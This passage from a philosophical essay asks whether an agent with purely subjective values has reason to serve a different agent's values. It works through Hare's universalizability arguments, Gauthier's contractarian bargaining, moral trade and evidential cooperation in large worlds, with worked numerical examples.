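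Rabinowicz finds this "somewhat less question-begging" than his own repair, but he doesn't know what entitles the professor to universalize a mere preference. Elstein replies that anyone who uses a preference to reach a moral verdict is treating it as a moral reason, and that moral reasons are universal. This seems right if the professor is already looking for a moral verdict. But if he only wants to decide how to get to work, he doesn't need to treat a wish about being Mary as a reason of any kind.

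### How far self-concern reaches

Zeno Vendler thought there was no gap. In his view, when I imagine being exactly as you are, I imagine the same situation from your point of view, not a different situation, and the "I" that changes places is a frame of consciousness with no features of its own. On this view, the professor's three preferences are about a single journey, so they conflict and he can weigh them.

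Rabinowicz argues that this solves one problem but creates a worse one. Conditional Reflection is plausible because people care about themselves. I want a doctor to treat me if I break my leg, and I might carry a phone in case that happens. This concern extends to situations in which I have another job or other tastes, but these are all situations that I, this particular person, could be in. If Vendler is right, the person in John's position is just John, and the professor's concern for himself doesn't extend to John. So Hare faces a dilemma. If swapping roles takes the professor to a new situation, his preferences don't conflict, and if it leaves him in the actual one, he has no need to acquire John's preferences.

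Elstein tries to avoid the problem by restating the argument in terms of "centred worlds", each of which is a world plus a location marking somebody's point of view. The professor's point of view and John's then count as two cases even though they belong to one world, and Elstein holds that prudence was always about points of view. This lets Hare keep both of his premises, but it leaves unexplained why my prudence should cover a point of view that is in fact yours.

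Rabinowicz's paper on role reversals gives an example that I think is hard for Hare to answer. A thief says that he is going to rob Jones, that he would take the robbery very badly if he were Jones, and that he doesn't care, because Jones means nothing to him. The thief seems to understand Jones perfectly well, and he hasn't contradicted himself. Rabinowicz concludes that the connection between saying "I" and caring is a psychological habit, and that people who can resist it have empathy without sympathy.

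A betting argument does not show that the thief is irrational either. A bookmaker can offer someone who violates a parallel principle about beliefs a set of bets that is certain to lose money, but only if the hypothetical situation has some chance of coming about. As Rabinowicz points out, the thief's chance of occupying exactly Jones's position is zero.

Conditional Reflection also has exceptions within a single life. If I were a sadist, I would want to cause pain, but knowing this doesn't make me want to cause pain in that case. Elstein adds the examples of a willing heroin addict and somebody who eats a lot of crisps because they falsely believe crisps are healthy. He concludes that I should reflect hypothetical preferences only after correcting them for ignorance and irrationality. For example, suppose I would like strawberry ice cream best but would mix up the tubs and reach for the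 chocolate. I now want to get the strawberry in that case.

He also leaves out "external" preferences, which aren't about the person's own life. I can know what it would be like to care deeply about Venice without now wanting Venice to survive in the case where I care about it, especially if I would never find out what happened.

The agents who value rainbows and puppies want things to exist that they may never see, so their preferences are external. If external preferences are left out, then, oddly, the rainbow-valuer doesn't have to reflect the puppy-valuer's wish for puppies even if the two are neighbours. Elstein further argues that fanatics should leave even their own ideals out of moral reasoning, since nobody else has reason to count them. The only thing left to weigh between the two agents would then be any pleasure they take in their creations.

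Without these restrictions, Conditional Reflection would imply that the rainbow-valuer wants puppies in the case where it is its neighbour. But a plain subjectivist has no reason to accept the unrestricted principle. The rainbow-valuer judges every world by the values it has, so it regards a preference for puppies much as I regard the preferences I would have as a sadist. Elstein would object that I need a positive reason to discount a hypothetical preference, beyond its differing from mine. The rainbow-valuer can reply that it has one, since satisfying the preference would mean fewer rainbows. So the argument depends on whether an agent must presume in favour of the preferences it would have in another's place, and nothing in the rainbow-valuer's values supports that presumption.

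Daskal's *Rethinking Hare's Analysis of Moral Thinking* (*Utilitas*, 2019) defends a more modest version of the argument. Hare treated prescriptions as expressions of preferences, so he thought Conditional Reflection held equally for both. Daskal is unsure that it holds for preferences and relies on it only for moral prescriptions. If someone fails to recognize their own worth, perhaps because of how others have conditioned them, I may have to reflect the prescriptions I think they would be inclined to make if they did recognize it. Daskal thinks this restricted argument puts important constraints on moral judgments, though reaching utilitarian conclusions would take a larger argument. It requires less of an agent than Hare's does. But if each agent decides which prescriptions are well informed, the rainbow-valuer might dismiss any prescription in favour of puppies as a mistake about what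 matters.

### The agent who was never created

In Hare's hypothetical cases, I take the place of somebody in the actual situation. If the coin landed heads, there is no puppy-valuer whose place the rainbow-valuer could take.

The rainbow-valuer could still regard the agent in the world where the coin landed tails as itself with different values. By the unrestricted form of Conditional Reflection, it would then want that world to contain puppies. This would be a surprising cross-world value for an agent that had seemed to care only about rainbows, but it wouldn't be a reason to make puppies here. The two worlds differ in their universal features because their agents have different values, so a moral judgment about one need not match a judgment about the other. Both repairs of the No-Conflict Problem relied on that match. The rainbow-valuer might adopt a universal rule that agents should make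 some of what they could have valued, but the rule "make what you value" is just as universal.

Hare did apply his argument to people who don't exist yet. If I am glad to be alive, he reasoned, I endorse my parents' decision to have me, and so, other things being equal, I must endorse bringing others like me into existence. This argument might have mattered to whoever was tossing the coin, but it can't help the puppy-valuer now, because making puppies won't bring the puppy-valuer into existence.

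### Someone who declines to make moral judgments

The professor can cycle to work without claiming that he ought to, and B can have A locked up without saying anything about right and wrong. According to Munzer (1984), in *Intuition and Security in Moral Philosophy*, a review of *Moral Thinking*, Hare acknowledged that his theory couldn't rule out "universal amoralism", the position of someone who makes no moral judgments at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Hare had little choice, because he held that no "ought" follows from an "is". If nobody could opt out of moralizing, the facts about other people's preferences would be enough to determine what each of us must prescribe.

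Hare had been thinking about the limits of moral argument since the 1940s. In an unpublished paper, Hare, who had been a prisoner on the Burma railway, imagined being an interpreter in a Japanese prison camp and trying to persuade the commander not to send sick men out to work on the railway. He would make the commander see what the orders would do to the men, and after that, he wrote, "I can only leave him to choose". *Is moral a dirty word* quotes Hare's 1968 warning to the philosopher G. J. Warnock, who wanted to define morality partly by its content, that people might opt out by answering, "We don't believe in making moral judgements." People can give the same answer to Hare, who defined morality by its logical form.

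Hare replied to them by appealing to self-interest. He conceded that being moral isn't always in our interest, but said we have prudential reasons to bring people up with a wide range of moral principles. Elstein thinks this falls well short of what Hare needs. Somebody could replace morality with "shmoralising", Elstein's name for a similar practice that doesn't require universal judgments. Hare's prudential reasons count against having no practice of this kind at all, but they don't obviously count against shmoralising.

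Elstein therefore turns to Kant. A fact can justify a norm only if a further norm makes the fact relevant, and that norm needs a justification too. The regress ends only if there is a basic norm that anyone who deliberates must accept. This norm can't depend on facts that distinguish one person from another, because treating those facts as relevant would require yet another norm. So the basic norm is universal, and we are committed to it by deliberating, whether or not we ever say "ought". David Enoch has objected to such arguments that a sceptic might play "the game of agency" half-heartedly, without adopting its aims. Elstein replies that being an agent means deliberating, and that nobody can deliberate without looking for the right answer.

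The plain subjectivist can resist earlier, because on that view values give reasons without first needing a justification, so the regress never starts. Even if the rainbow-valuer accepted that its basic norm must be universal, it could offer "Make as many rainbows as possible", which mentions no individual and applies to everyone. Elstein would ask what makes rainbows relevant, and the rainbow-valuer would answer that it values them. To get from that answer to a conclusion about puppies, Elstein would still need a form of Conditional Reflection that covers preferences about things other than one's own life, and he rejects that form.

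Hare's appeal to self-interest at least starts from something the rainbow-valuer accepts, if we count whatever produces more rainbows as being in its interest. How much the appeal can achieve depends on whom the rainbow-valuer has to deal with. For example, if a neighbour will trade prisms for puppies, the rainbow-valuer may have an excellent reason to make some puppies.

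## Cooperation as a bargain between agents who know their values

Even without proposing a trade, a neighbour can give the rainbow-valuer reasons that any subjectivist can accept for making puppies. Brian Tomasik lists several in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014). We usually deal with the same groups again, and they can treat us as we treated them. People feel gratitude and loyalty towards those who helped them, often even when they have nothing more to gain. A reputation for fairness is useful, and each refusal to help weakens a norm of cooperation that protects our own projects too. Tomasik concludes that we should help other value systems when we can do them a lot of good with little sacrifice, and stop if they work against us. He thinks this holds even if we don't care at all what they want.

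In his main example, two clubs at a university fair promote rival text editors, Emacs and Vi. An hour spent organizing the fair brings each club 10 email sign-ups. An hour spent on a club's own booth brings that club 15 and the other none. Each club considers the other's editor harmful, so it subtracts half a point from its own score for every sign-up the other club gets. If each club has an hour to spend, the scores are as follows, with the Emacs club's score first.

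| | Vi organizes | Vi works on its booth |
|---|---|---|
| **Emacs organizes** | 10, 10 | −2.5, 20 |
| **Emacs works on its booth** | 20, −2.5 | 7.5, 7.5 |

A club scores 10 points more by working on its own booth, whatever the other club does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both clubs do better if both organize than if both work on their own booths, even though each counts the other's success as a loss. If the fair takes place every year, each club also has to consider how the other will respond next time.

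Most of these reasons apply only if other people can see what we do. Tomasik still advises against cheating in secret, because one slip could ruin a reputation and deception may show in ways the deceiver doesn't notice. He thinks it is best to be someone who really wants to help other value systems, though he concedes there may be "a little bit of faith" in this advice.

### Compromise instead of a fight

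Groups can also gain by compromising over something they would otherwise fight for. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines deep ecologists and animal welfarists competing for control of the future. The ecologists want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, while the welfarists want to end the suffering in them. Each side has a 50% chance of winning. Winning is worth 100 and losing 0, so fighting has an expected value of 50 for each side. But the ecologists care more about large animals and the variety of species than about the number of insects. The welfarists could offer to remove 60% of the suffering animals, choosing those the ecologists would miss least. Tomasik supposes that each side would find this about 60% as good as victory, so each would get 60 for certain.

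The rainbow-valuer would gain less from such a deal, because each extra rainbow is worth as much to it as the last. Suppose it and a neighbouring puppy-valuer are equally likely to win a fight over a stock of materials that suits both equally well. Half the stock for certain is worth as much to each as an even chance of all of it, so a deal would save them only the resources they would have spent fighting. They could gain more if some of the materials were better for rainbows and the rest better for puppies. An agent whose utility is the square of the matter it controls would even prefer to fight, because an even chance of M units is worth M²/2 to it, while half of M for certain is worth only M²/4.

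How much each side gets depends on how likely it would be to win. Tomasik accepts that this makes compromise a matter of "might makes right". He doesn't like this but sees no way to avoid it.

### Gauthier's constrained maximizers

The philosopher David Gauthier wanted to show that an agent with no concern for others has reason to cooperate even when it could cheat and never meet them again. Gauthier (1983), in *The Incompleat Egoist*, a lecture he gave three years before his book *Morals by Agreement*, calls such agents "egoists". He means anyone who maximizes what they value, as long as their values don't simply depend on other people's. The rainbow-valuer is therefore an egoist in his sense, though it isn't selfish. Unlike Hare, Gauthier didn't assume that a reason for one person to prefer an outcome is a reason for everyone.

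Egoists do badly as a group. Suppose ten people can each pay $5 towards a public good, and each payment gives all ten of them $1 worth of benefit. If they all pay, each gets $10 worth of benefit for $5. But whatever the others do, a person's own payment brings him only $1, so ten egoists pay nothing. Gauthier argued that this does not make egoism self-defeating, because each egoist does badly only because the other nine did not pay, and he could not have done better by paying himself. In 1967 Gauthier had written that someone who needs a non-moral reason for being moral cannot have one, but by 1983 he thought he had been wrong.

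He had come to think that the way people choose affects the opportunities they get. He compared egoists with conditional cooperators, whom he later called constrained maximizers. A constrained maximizer cooperates if she expects the other party to cooperate, and otherwise acts like an egoist. In the example of the two islands, each agent gets 3 if both help and 2 if both keep. If only one helps, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. If each agent can tell how the other is disposed to act, a constrained maximizer gets 3 from meeting another and 2 from meeting an egoist. An egoist gets 2 from meeting anyone, because no constrained maximizer will help it.

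Gauthier acknowledged that in practice the result depends on how well people can read each other and on how many cooperators there are. Suppose half of the population are constrained maximizers, who recognize each other and cooperate in 80% of their meetings with one another, but mistake an egoist for one of their own 10% of the time. A constrained maximizer then averages 2.8 with other constrained maximizers and 1.8 with egoists, or 2.3 overall. An egoist averages 2.3 with constrained maximizers and 2 with other egoists, or 2.15 overall. If constrained maximizers mistake egoists for their own kind 20% of the time, the egoist does better, averaging 2.3 overall to the constrained maximizer's 2.2.

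This argument applies even to people who will meet only once, because it doesn't rely on reputation. It also doesn't rely on one agent's choice being evidence about another's. Suppose the puppy-valuer has to act first, and the rainbow-valuer sees that it has helped. An evidential reasoner would now keep its materials, since its choice gives it no further evidence about what the puppy-valuer did. A constrained maximizer would help anyway and get 3 instead of 5. But if the puppy-valuer can foresee which kind of agent it is dealing with, it will help only the constrained maximizer.

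Even so, an agent can have good reason to acquire a disposition without having reason to do everything the disposition leads to. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* describes Gauthier as moving from the claim that it is rational to acquire the disposition to be moral to the claim that, once someone has it, it is rational to act morally towards similar people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* reports an objection that Jean Hampton first made to Thomas Hobbes. If people's reasoning stops them from cooperating before they make an agreement, the same reasoning should stop them from keeping it. Gauthier answers that they can retrain themselves, but many philosophers doubt that this is enough. The rainbow-valuer clearly has a reason to become a constrained maximizer if its neighbours can tell the difference. It is much less clear whether it has a reason to help once its neighbour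 has done so, because helping at that point would only leave it with fewer rainbows.

### What the bargainers would agree to

Cooperators also need terms, and according to Gauthier they should follow the ones that rational bargainers would reach. Suppose the rainbow-valuer and its neighbour can each use their own materials to produce 1 unit of utility for themselves. If the rainbow-valuer gives all its materials to its neighbour's cause, the neighbour gets 2 units. If the neighbour gives all its materials to the rainbow-valuer's cause, the rainbow-valuer gets 3. Each can also divide its materials between the two uses.

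1. Without an agreement, each gets 1.
2. The most the rainbow-valuer could get without leaving its neighbour worse off than that is 3½, a gain of 2½. The most the neighbour could get on the same condition is 2⅔, a gain of 1⅔.
3. They can't both have their maximum, so each must make a concession, which Gauthier measures as the share of its maximum gain that it gives up.
4. He selects the agreement in which the largest concession is as small as possible. In this case each gives up a third of its maximum gain. The rainbow-valuer ends up with 2⅔ and its neighbour with 2⅑.

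To reach this result, the rainbow-valuer makes only puppies, while the neighbour uses eight-ninths of its materials for rainbows and the rest for puppies. The method doesn't require a common scale for the two agents' utilities, because it compares only shares. Rational bargainers could instead use the mathematician John Nash's solution, which maximizes the product of the two gains. Each agent would then make only what the other values, giving the rainbow-valuer 3 and its neighbour 2. In 2013 Gauthier stopped describing the problem as a bargain, but his new formula, which makes the smallest proportionate gain as large as possible, gives the same division here as his old one.

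The bargainers in Gauthier's theory know what they own, and each is "fully aware of his or her particular circumstances, capacities, and concerns". Gauthier contrasted them with the people in John Rawls's theory of justice, who choose principles from behind a veil of ignorance. Since those people can't tell themselves apart from anyone else, they have nothing to bargain over, and one person could make the choice for all of them. Gauthier thought Rawls's approach left out what was distinctive about dealing with other rational agents.

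If bargainers know how strong they are, the strong may try to profit from having already hurt the weak. Gauthier rules this out with what he calls the Lockean proviso, under which nobody may come to the bargain having improved their own position by worsening someone else's. Suppose a strong castaway beats a weaker one into growing food for him, then offers to stop the beatings if the weaker man will keep working willingly. This deal would make both better off, but the proviso requires them to bargain from the positions they would have held without the beatings, so the weaker man should hold out for better terms.

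Joe Carlsmith asks why the strong man would accept this. If the weaker man can commit to refusing unfair offers, the strong man can commit to refusing fair ones. Gauthier's defenders reply that people tend not to keep agreements made under coercion, which gives the strong man a reason to start from fairer terms. But the strength of that reason depends on how well he can enforce the agreement. Gauthier admitted that people with better technology can often violate the proviso and get the weak to go along. The proviso may be a good moral principle, but it is hard to see why every agent who wants only rainbows would have reason to adopt it.

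### Big and Little

In another of Carlsmith's examples, the weaker party can't even hold out for better terms. Big and Little are two men, and Big cares only about his own happiness. Each can create either one happy day for himself or two for the other man. Big can also create three happy days for himself by burning Little alive.

Without the third option, the two men would agree to give each other two days, since each would otherwise have only one. With it, Big would get one day less from that agreement than from burning Little. Little could offer to give Big two days and let him create a third for himself, but then Little would have none, and Big would have no more than he could get by burning him. Since Little can't offer Big anything better, Big has no reason to cooperate, and Gauthier's theory permits him to burn Little.

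The proviso doesn't protect Little, because it applies only to people who intend to cooperate. A veil of ignorance might protect him, since someone who didn't know whether he was Big or Little would have to consider the chance of being burned, but Gauthier's bargainers know who they are. Carlsmith adds that the protection the theory gives people also depends on their ability to detect deceit. Someone may be safe from a clumsy con artist but not from a skilled one, who can pass for a cooperator and cheat him.

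A plain subjectivist would also have to say that Big has no reason to spare Little. The example therefore counts most heavily against Gauthier's claim to have derived morality from rational choice. He could still be right about the much weaker claim that people who can benefit one another have reason to cooperate.

### The wrong kind of reason

Even if Little could offer Big enough to be worth sparing, many people would object to Big's reason for sparing him. Carlsmith describes an egoist who beats up a sleeping homeless man for fun and gets away with it. On Gauthier's theory, if this is a mistake, it is a complicated kind of imprudence, like saving too little for retirement. The victim's suffering matters only because he would have bargained for protection from it. The philosopher Nicholas Southwood similarly objects that, on this theory, a wrongdoer has no reason to feel guilt or remorse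 and should at most be angry with himself for acting irrationally.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several replies to this objection. Other people's concerns enter Gauthier's theory through the bargain and the proviso. Kantian theories, which ground morality in the agent's own rationality, may face the same objection. Gauthier also expected people who live by fair agreements to develop real concern for their partners, but this is a prediction about human psychology and needn't hold for the rainbow-valuer.

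Carlsmith once considered the objection almost decisive but now gives it less weight. Gauthier can agree that people who care about others have reason to help them, but he is looking for a reason to offer those who don't care. A subjectivist who wants to give a machine that values only paperclips a reason to treat people well has to find one that involves paperclips. Carlsmith also thinks Gauthier captures the way morality can feel like a tax that people have reason to accept. He can imagine feeling warmth towards aliens with completely different values who could have betrayed us but didn't, even if they weren't conscious. Still, he finds Gauthier's morality too cold and wouldn't rely on it to protect the weak.

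The objection is about what morality is, and someone could accept that objection and still agree that the rainbow-valuer has a reason to make puppies for a neighbour who will return the favour.

### Trade between moral views

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, argues that subjectivists should expect to need such bargains because their values are unlikely to converge. If there is no objectively correct way to reflect, people will reflect differently and reach different values. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on which experiences were best and which physical structures produced them most efficiently. The essay suggests moral trade instead. In its simple example, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about reducing littering, so he starts to recycle, she stops littering,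 and both think the world is better as a result.

On a much larger scale, people with common-sense values might be almost completely satisfied with the Milky Way, leaving every other galaxy to a small group of utilitarians who want as much happiness as possible. Each group would get nearly everything it wants. But according to the essay, two groups probably wouldn't gain much from trade if each always wanted more resources and had its own very particular use for them. The rainbow-valuer and its neighbour are in this position if the same materials suit both of them equally well. Such groups could still gain if they found a "hybrid good", a single thing that both value. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom could together create beings that are blissful and wise.

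Existing opportunities for moral trade often go unused. Tomasik cites a suggestion by the philosopher Toby Ord that charities for and against gun control should take some of the money they spend offsetting each other and give it to a cause both support. Tomasik suspects that each side overestimates how much its own campaigning achieves, and that some donors mainly want to show which side they are on. Forethought expects advanced AI to make agreements easier to find and enforce.

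Dealing with people who have different values also creates opportunities for extortion. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat them unless he gives her some of his resources. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice. Gauthier's proviso would rule out this threat, but an agent who could profit from making it might have no reason to accept the proviso. According to Forethought, on views that give bad outcomes much more weight than good ones, spending even a small share of resources on carrying out threats could destroy most of the future's value.

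### Who gets a place at the table

Since a bargain has to benefit everyone in it, each party must be able to contribute something or at least cause trouble if left out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this requirement could exclude animals, the global poor and people with severe disabilities. Lawrence Becker argues that most disabled people can contribute if society accommodates them, and that mutual insurance could cover the rest. But people who know they are healthy may refuse to pay as much as those who already need care. Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis argue that vulnerable people also contribute by building trust, which makes agreements easier to enforce.

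Andrew Cohen suggests that bargaining can protect animals indirectly. Bob can refuse to make an agreement with Jane unless she recognizes duties to his dog, Rosko. Rosko is then protected without having to offer Jane anything, but only if Bob cares about him and has enough to bargain with. People alive now who care about future people could protect them in the same way.

If the rainbow-valuer's neighbour wanted the never-created puppy-valuer's values to count for something, it could make this a condition of trade. The rainbow-valuer would then have reason to make puppies, but only because the neighbour wanted it to, since the puppy-valuer itself has nothing to offer or withhold. Gauthier's bargain is also imaginary, in that nobody actually negotiates it, but this doesn't give the puppy-valuer a place in it. A constrained maximizer follows the terms only when she expects actual partners to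 follow them as well, and the puppy-valuer never will. A puppy-valuer that exists beyond the reach of any signal can't negotiate either, but it can still do its part by making rainbows.

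## Cooperation through correlated choice in a large universe

A puppy-valuer too far away for any signal to reach will never learn what the rainbow-valuer did, so it can't reward help or punish a refusal. Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), argues that the two may still have reason to help each other if they make decisions in similar ways.

He starts from a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter. Without communicating, each must choose between giving $2 to every other player and keeping $5 for themselves. Each gets $38 if they all give and $5 if they all keep. Giving costs the giver $5 whatever the others do. But the letter also says that Hofstadter picked the players because they think about such problems in similar ways. If I decide to give, I should therefore expect more of the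 other 19 to give too. According to evidential decision theory, I should give if my estimate of each other player's chance of giving is more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points, higher when I give than when I keep.

When Hofstadter ran a similar game with his friends and colleagues, fourteen kept and six gave. One of the six gave because he didn't want a reputation as a defector. Oesterheld suspects that most people don't reason from correlation in everyday life. We also usually have better evidence about our neighbours than our own choices provide, and we can reward or punish them. Oesterheld therefore applies the idea to agents we will never meet.

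1. The universe probably contains an enormous number of agents who can never affect me.
2. Some of them reason about such choices much as I do but value different things.
3. If I decide to help other agents' values, this is evidence that these agents do the same, and some of what they do will serve my values.
4. If help costs the giver less than it is worth to those it serves, I should expect more of what I value if I help.

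Later writers call this evidential cooperation in large worlds. The rainbow-valuer keeps its own values and makes puppies only because doing so is evidence of more rainbows elsewhere. Oesterheld says that cooperating agents in effect adopt a new utility function, but as a means of satisfying the one they already have. He compares them to an egoist in sixteenth-century Spain who behaves like a good Catholic to stay out of trouble. His argument gives no reason to help agents who don't reason this way, including most philosophers, by his count, as well as young children and animals.

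The argument also assumes that the other agents exist. Oesterheld cites the physicist Max Tegmark, who calls a spatially infinite universe the simplest and most popular cosmological model. In such a universe, many coins like the one that produced the rainbow-valuer have landed tails, so there are puppy-valuers to cooperate with. But the puppy-valuer that this particular coin would have produced doesn't exist, so trade with it needs a different argument.

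### A trade between two worlds

Suppose the rainbow-valuer and a puppy-valuer each control a world with 100 units of resources. Each agent's utility is the sum of the square roots of the amounts of its good in the two worlds. If each agent spends everything on the good it values, each gets √100 + √0 = 10. If both split their resources evenly between the two goods, each gets √50 + √50, or about 14.1, so both gain even though each knows all along what it values.

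The rainbow-valuer can't make its help conditional on the puppy-valuer's. Splitting reduces what it gets at home from 10 to √50, or about 7.1, a loss of about 2.9. It gains 7.1 if the puppy-valuer also splits. By evidential reasoning, it should split if its doing so is evidence that raises the probability of the puppy-valuer splitting by more than 2.9/7.1, or about 41 percentage points.

The gain depends on diminishing returns within each world. If each agent's utility were the square root of the total of its good in both worlds, it would get √100 = 10 by keeping and √(50 + 50) = 10 by splitting. The original rainbow-valuer, whose returns never diminish, would also gain nothing. Oesterheld expects cases with no gain to be rare, because most resources suit some purposes better than others. On the two islands described earlier, where an agent that helps gives up 2 units and the other gets 3,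 even the original rainbow-valuer should help if its choice raises the probability that the other helps by more than two-thirds.

### Kindness, correlation and reciprocity

The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses a dilemma to separate correlation from other reasons to cooperate. Two civilizations see each other through a wormhole and will never meet again. One person from each plays a game in which a cooperator accepts a 1% risk of dying and a defector imposes a 2% risk on the other player. Each player is safer defecting whatever the other does, but if both defect, each has a 2% chance of dying, compared with 1% if both cooperate.

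Let K be how much I value the other player's survival compared with my own. Let C be how much more likely the other player is to cooperate if I do, because we think alike. Let R be how much more likely they are to cooperate because they predict my choice and respond in kind. Cooperating adds 1 percentage point to my risk. It also takes 2 points off the other player's risk, which is worth 2K to me, and I should expect my own risk to be lower by 2(C + R) points because they are more likely to cooperate. So I should cooperate if K + C + R > 0.5. If each of the three is 0.2, their sum is 0.6 and I should cooperate, even though none of them would be enough alone.

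This rule slightly favours cooperation because it leaves out the extra risk the other player takes by cooperating, which also matters to me if I am kind. With these numbers, including that risk would raise the threshold only to 0.54.

K is zero for the rainbow-valuer. Gauthier's constrained maximizers rely on R, since they cooperate with people whose dispositions they can read, while Oesterheld's argument relies on C. Christiano thinks C is probably above zero for a single pair of strangers, but may be extremely small.

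The calculation changes if vast numbers of pairs across the universe play the same game. K and C now differ from player to player, and E[K] and E[C] are their averages. If I cooperate, I should expect an extra fraction E[C] of all players to cooperate. The people they spare are a random selection, about whom I care to the average degree, so the benefit is 2·E[C]·E[K]. The people who bear the cost are those whose choices go with mine, and I may care about them more than average. The cost is therefore E[C·K], the average of the two quantities multiplied together for each player. I should cooperate if

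2·E[C]·E[K] > E[C·K].

Suppose I care fully about a tenth of the players and not at all about the rest. If my choice is equally correlated with everyone's, the left side is twice the right, and I should cooperate. If it is correlated only with the choices of the tenth I care about, the left side is a fifth of the right, and I should defect. In general, I should cooperate if my correlation with the rest is more than four-ninths as strong as my correlation with that tenth. The overall strength of the correlations doesn't matter, since dividing every C by a thousand divides both sides by a thousand.

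This is why Christiano thinks the argument is much weaker for selfish people. They care mainly about observers very similar to themselves, and those are the people whose choices are most correlated with theirs. The argument works better for an agent that wants rainbows everywhere. Such an agent doesn't care about the players for their own sake, but K can stand for how many rainbows depend on a player's survival.

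Christiano adds that reciprocity may matter even between poor predictors. If all you can tell about me is that I tend to overthink things, your prediction covers everyone who fits that description. If I cooperate, that is evidence that you will treat all of us better, and all of us share the burden. He says the most doubtful step is treating your uncertainty about my choice as uncertainty about which of these people I am, and he warns that his whole picture may be wrong.

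### Choosing a compromise without talking

In the trade between two worlds, an even split is the obvious compromise because the agents' situations mirror each other, but most situations are less symmetrical. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) treats the choice of a compromise as a bargaining problem, although the agents don't actually bargain. If one solution follows from principles that similar agents would all find plausible, they may all choose it.

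He first shows that, under certain conditions, the agents must all maximize the same weighted sum of their utilities, or they will miss gains that everyone could have had. Suppose that in the square-root trade, each agent gives its own utility twice the weight of the other's. Each then keeps 80 units, hands over 20, and gets a utility of about 13.4 instead of 14.1. At that point, each could give up a little of its own utility to produce twice as much for the other, so both would gain by giving more. Oesterheld also concludes that an agent should give its own values no special weight when it decides what to do in its own world.

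Choosing the weights is harder, since the agents' utilities have no common scale. One proposal is to rescale each utility function so that all of them vary equally across the possible outcomes, then add them up. Treutlein rejects this because it can leave an agent worse off for cooperating. In his example, maximizing the rescaled sum requires one player to give up 1 unit, with nothing in return, so that another can gain 3. He prefers Nash's solution, which maximizes the product of everyone's gains.

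He also proves that Nash's solution can be a "dependency equilibrium", meaning that there is a consistent set of beliefs about how the agents' choices are correlated under which each agent does best by choosing its part. But the same is true of any outcome that leaves everyone at least as well off as if they had all served only their own values. So the proof shows that cooperation is coherent, but not that anyone should expect distant agents to pick Nash's solution. For that, Treutlein relies on an informal judgment that agents who look for plausible principles will find the same ones.

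Some agents might also do better in a smaller group. In another of his examples, three players would get 3 each without cooperating. Nash's solution gives two of them about 4.3 and the third about 5.7, although the third can do little for the others. The first two could get 5 each by cooperating only with each other.

The gains also depend on how common each agent believes the other's values to be. Suppose there are very many worlds and the agents have the same square-root utilities as before. If each believes that half of the other worlds belong to the other kind of agent, an even split raises its expected utility by about 41%. But an agent might reasonably take its own existence as evidence that its values are common. If each believes that only a quarter of the other worlds belong to the other kind, then under Nash's solution each hands over 10 of its 100 units, and the gain falls to about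 5%. The gain falls less steeply if returns diminish faster. With logarithmic utilities and a billion units of resources per world, Treutlein's formula gives a gain of about 93% when the other kind's share is half and 30% when it is a quarter.

### How much correlation is enough

Very few distant agents are near-copies of us, so our choices may be only weak evidence about theirs. Oesterheld replies that there are enough distant agents to make up for this. Suppose the square-root trade involves a billion worlds of each kind, and that if the rainbow-valuer splits, every other agent is one percentage point likelier to split. If it splits, it should then expect ten million more puppy-valuers to split, which adds about 71 million to its utility, and ten million more rainbow-valuers to split, which subtracts about 29 million, while the utility it gives up in its own world is negligible by comparison.

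*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a set of replies to common objections, argues that this differs from Pascal's mugging, in which somebody persuades you to hand over your wallet by promising an astronomical reward that you think almost certainly won't come. It argues that a small, more or less independent chance of influencing each of a billion agents makes it nearly certain that we influence many of them. The comparison would be fair only if we probably influenced none of them and had a slight chance of influencing them all.

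Uneven correlation is a more serious problem than weak correlation. In the trade with a billion worlds of each kind, an even split benefits the rainbow-valuer only if their choice is at least 41% as strongly correlated with puppy-valuers' choices as with those of other rainbow-valuers. If it is only a tenth as strong, the best policy is to give about 1 unit out of 100, which gains half a percent. Treutlein shows that doubting whether other agents' choices are correlated with one's own has the same effect in his model as believing that there are fewer of them.

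Oesterheld doesn't expect a large difference, because any decision theory can be combined with any values. A sadist and a saint could both reason from correlation, and sadists who did so would cooperate to bring about more torture. This shows that agents with different values can reason alike, but they may do so much less often than agents with the same values, because whatever shapes an agent's values may also shape how it thinks.

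A causal decision theorist will object that this evidence shouldn't count, because the rainbow-valuer's choice causes nothing in other worlds. Critics of evidential reasoning often cite a case in which smoking is harmless but a medical condition makes people both smoke and get cancer. Giving up smoking would then be good news about a person's health, but it wouldn't prevent cancer. Defenders reply that a smoker who notices the desire to smoke already has the evidence and learns nothing more from smoking. Oesterheld adds that cooperation is different because no separate condition produces the agents' choices. The agents reason similarly, and I don't know what my reasoning will conclude until I finish it.

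Someone who still favours causal theory might cooperate as a hedge. William MacAskill and others argue that even a small credence in evidential theory should be enough to favour cooperation, because so much more is at stake if evidential theory is true. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* expresses reservations about betting on a theory one finds absurd, but argues that no one should be that confident of causal theory.

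### Unknown values and local values

The rainbow-valuer can't look up what distant agents want. In the two-world trade, suppose each agent tries to make what the other values but may make something the other finds worthless. If the agents' choices are perfectly correlated, an even split still benefits both agents as long as these attempts succeed more than 41% of the time. That success rate may be hard to reach. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile, so that a future reflecting all of them except our dislike of boredom might repeat one excellent experience for ever.

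Oesterheld thinks values are less fragile than that. He also points out that we don't need to hit any particular target, because if evolved beings have similar values, an attempt to help one group that goes slightly wrong may help another. We also don't know how common our own values are. People on Earth already disagree about what matters, so it would be odd to assume that ours are the most widespread in the universe. This is a good reason not to ignore other values altogether, but it gives the rainbow-valuer little reason to choose puppies over the many other things somebody might want. Oesterheld's advice is accordingly broad. He recommends moral pluralism and making sure that our descendants, who may know more about distant values, are willing to cooperate.

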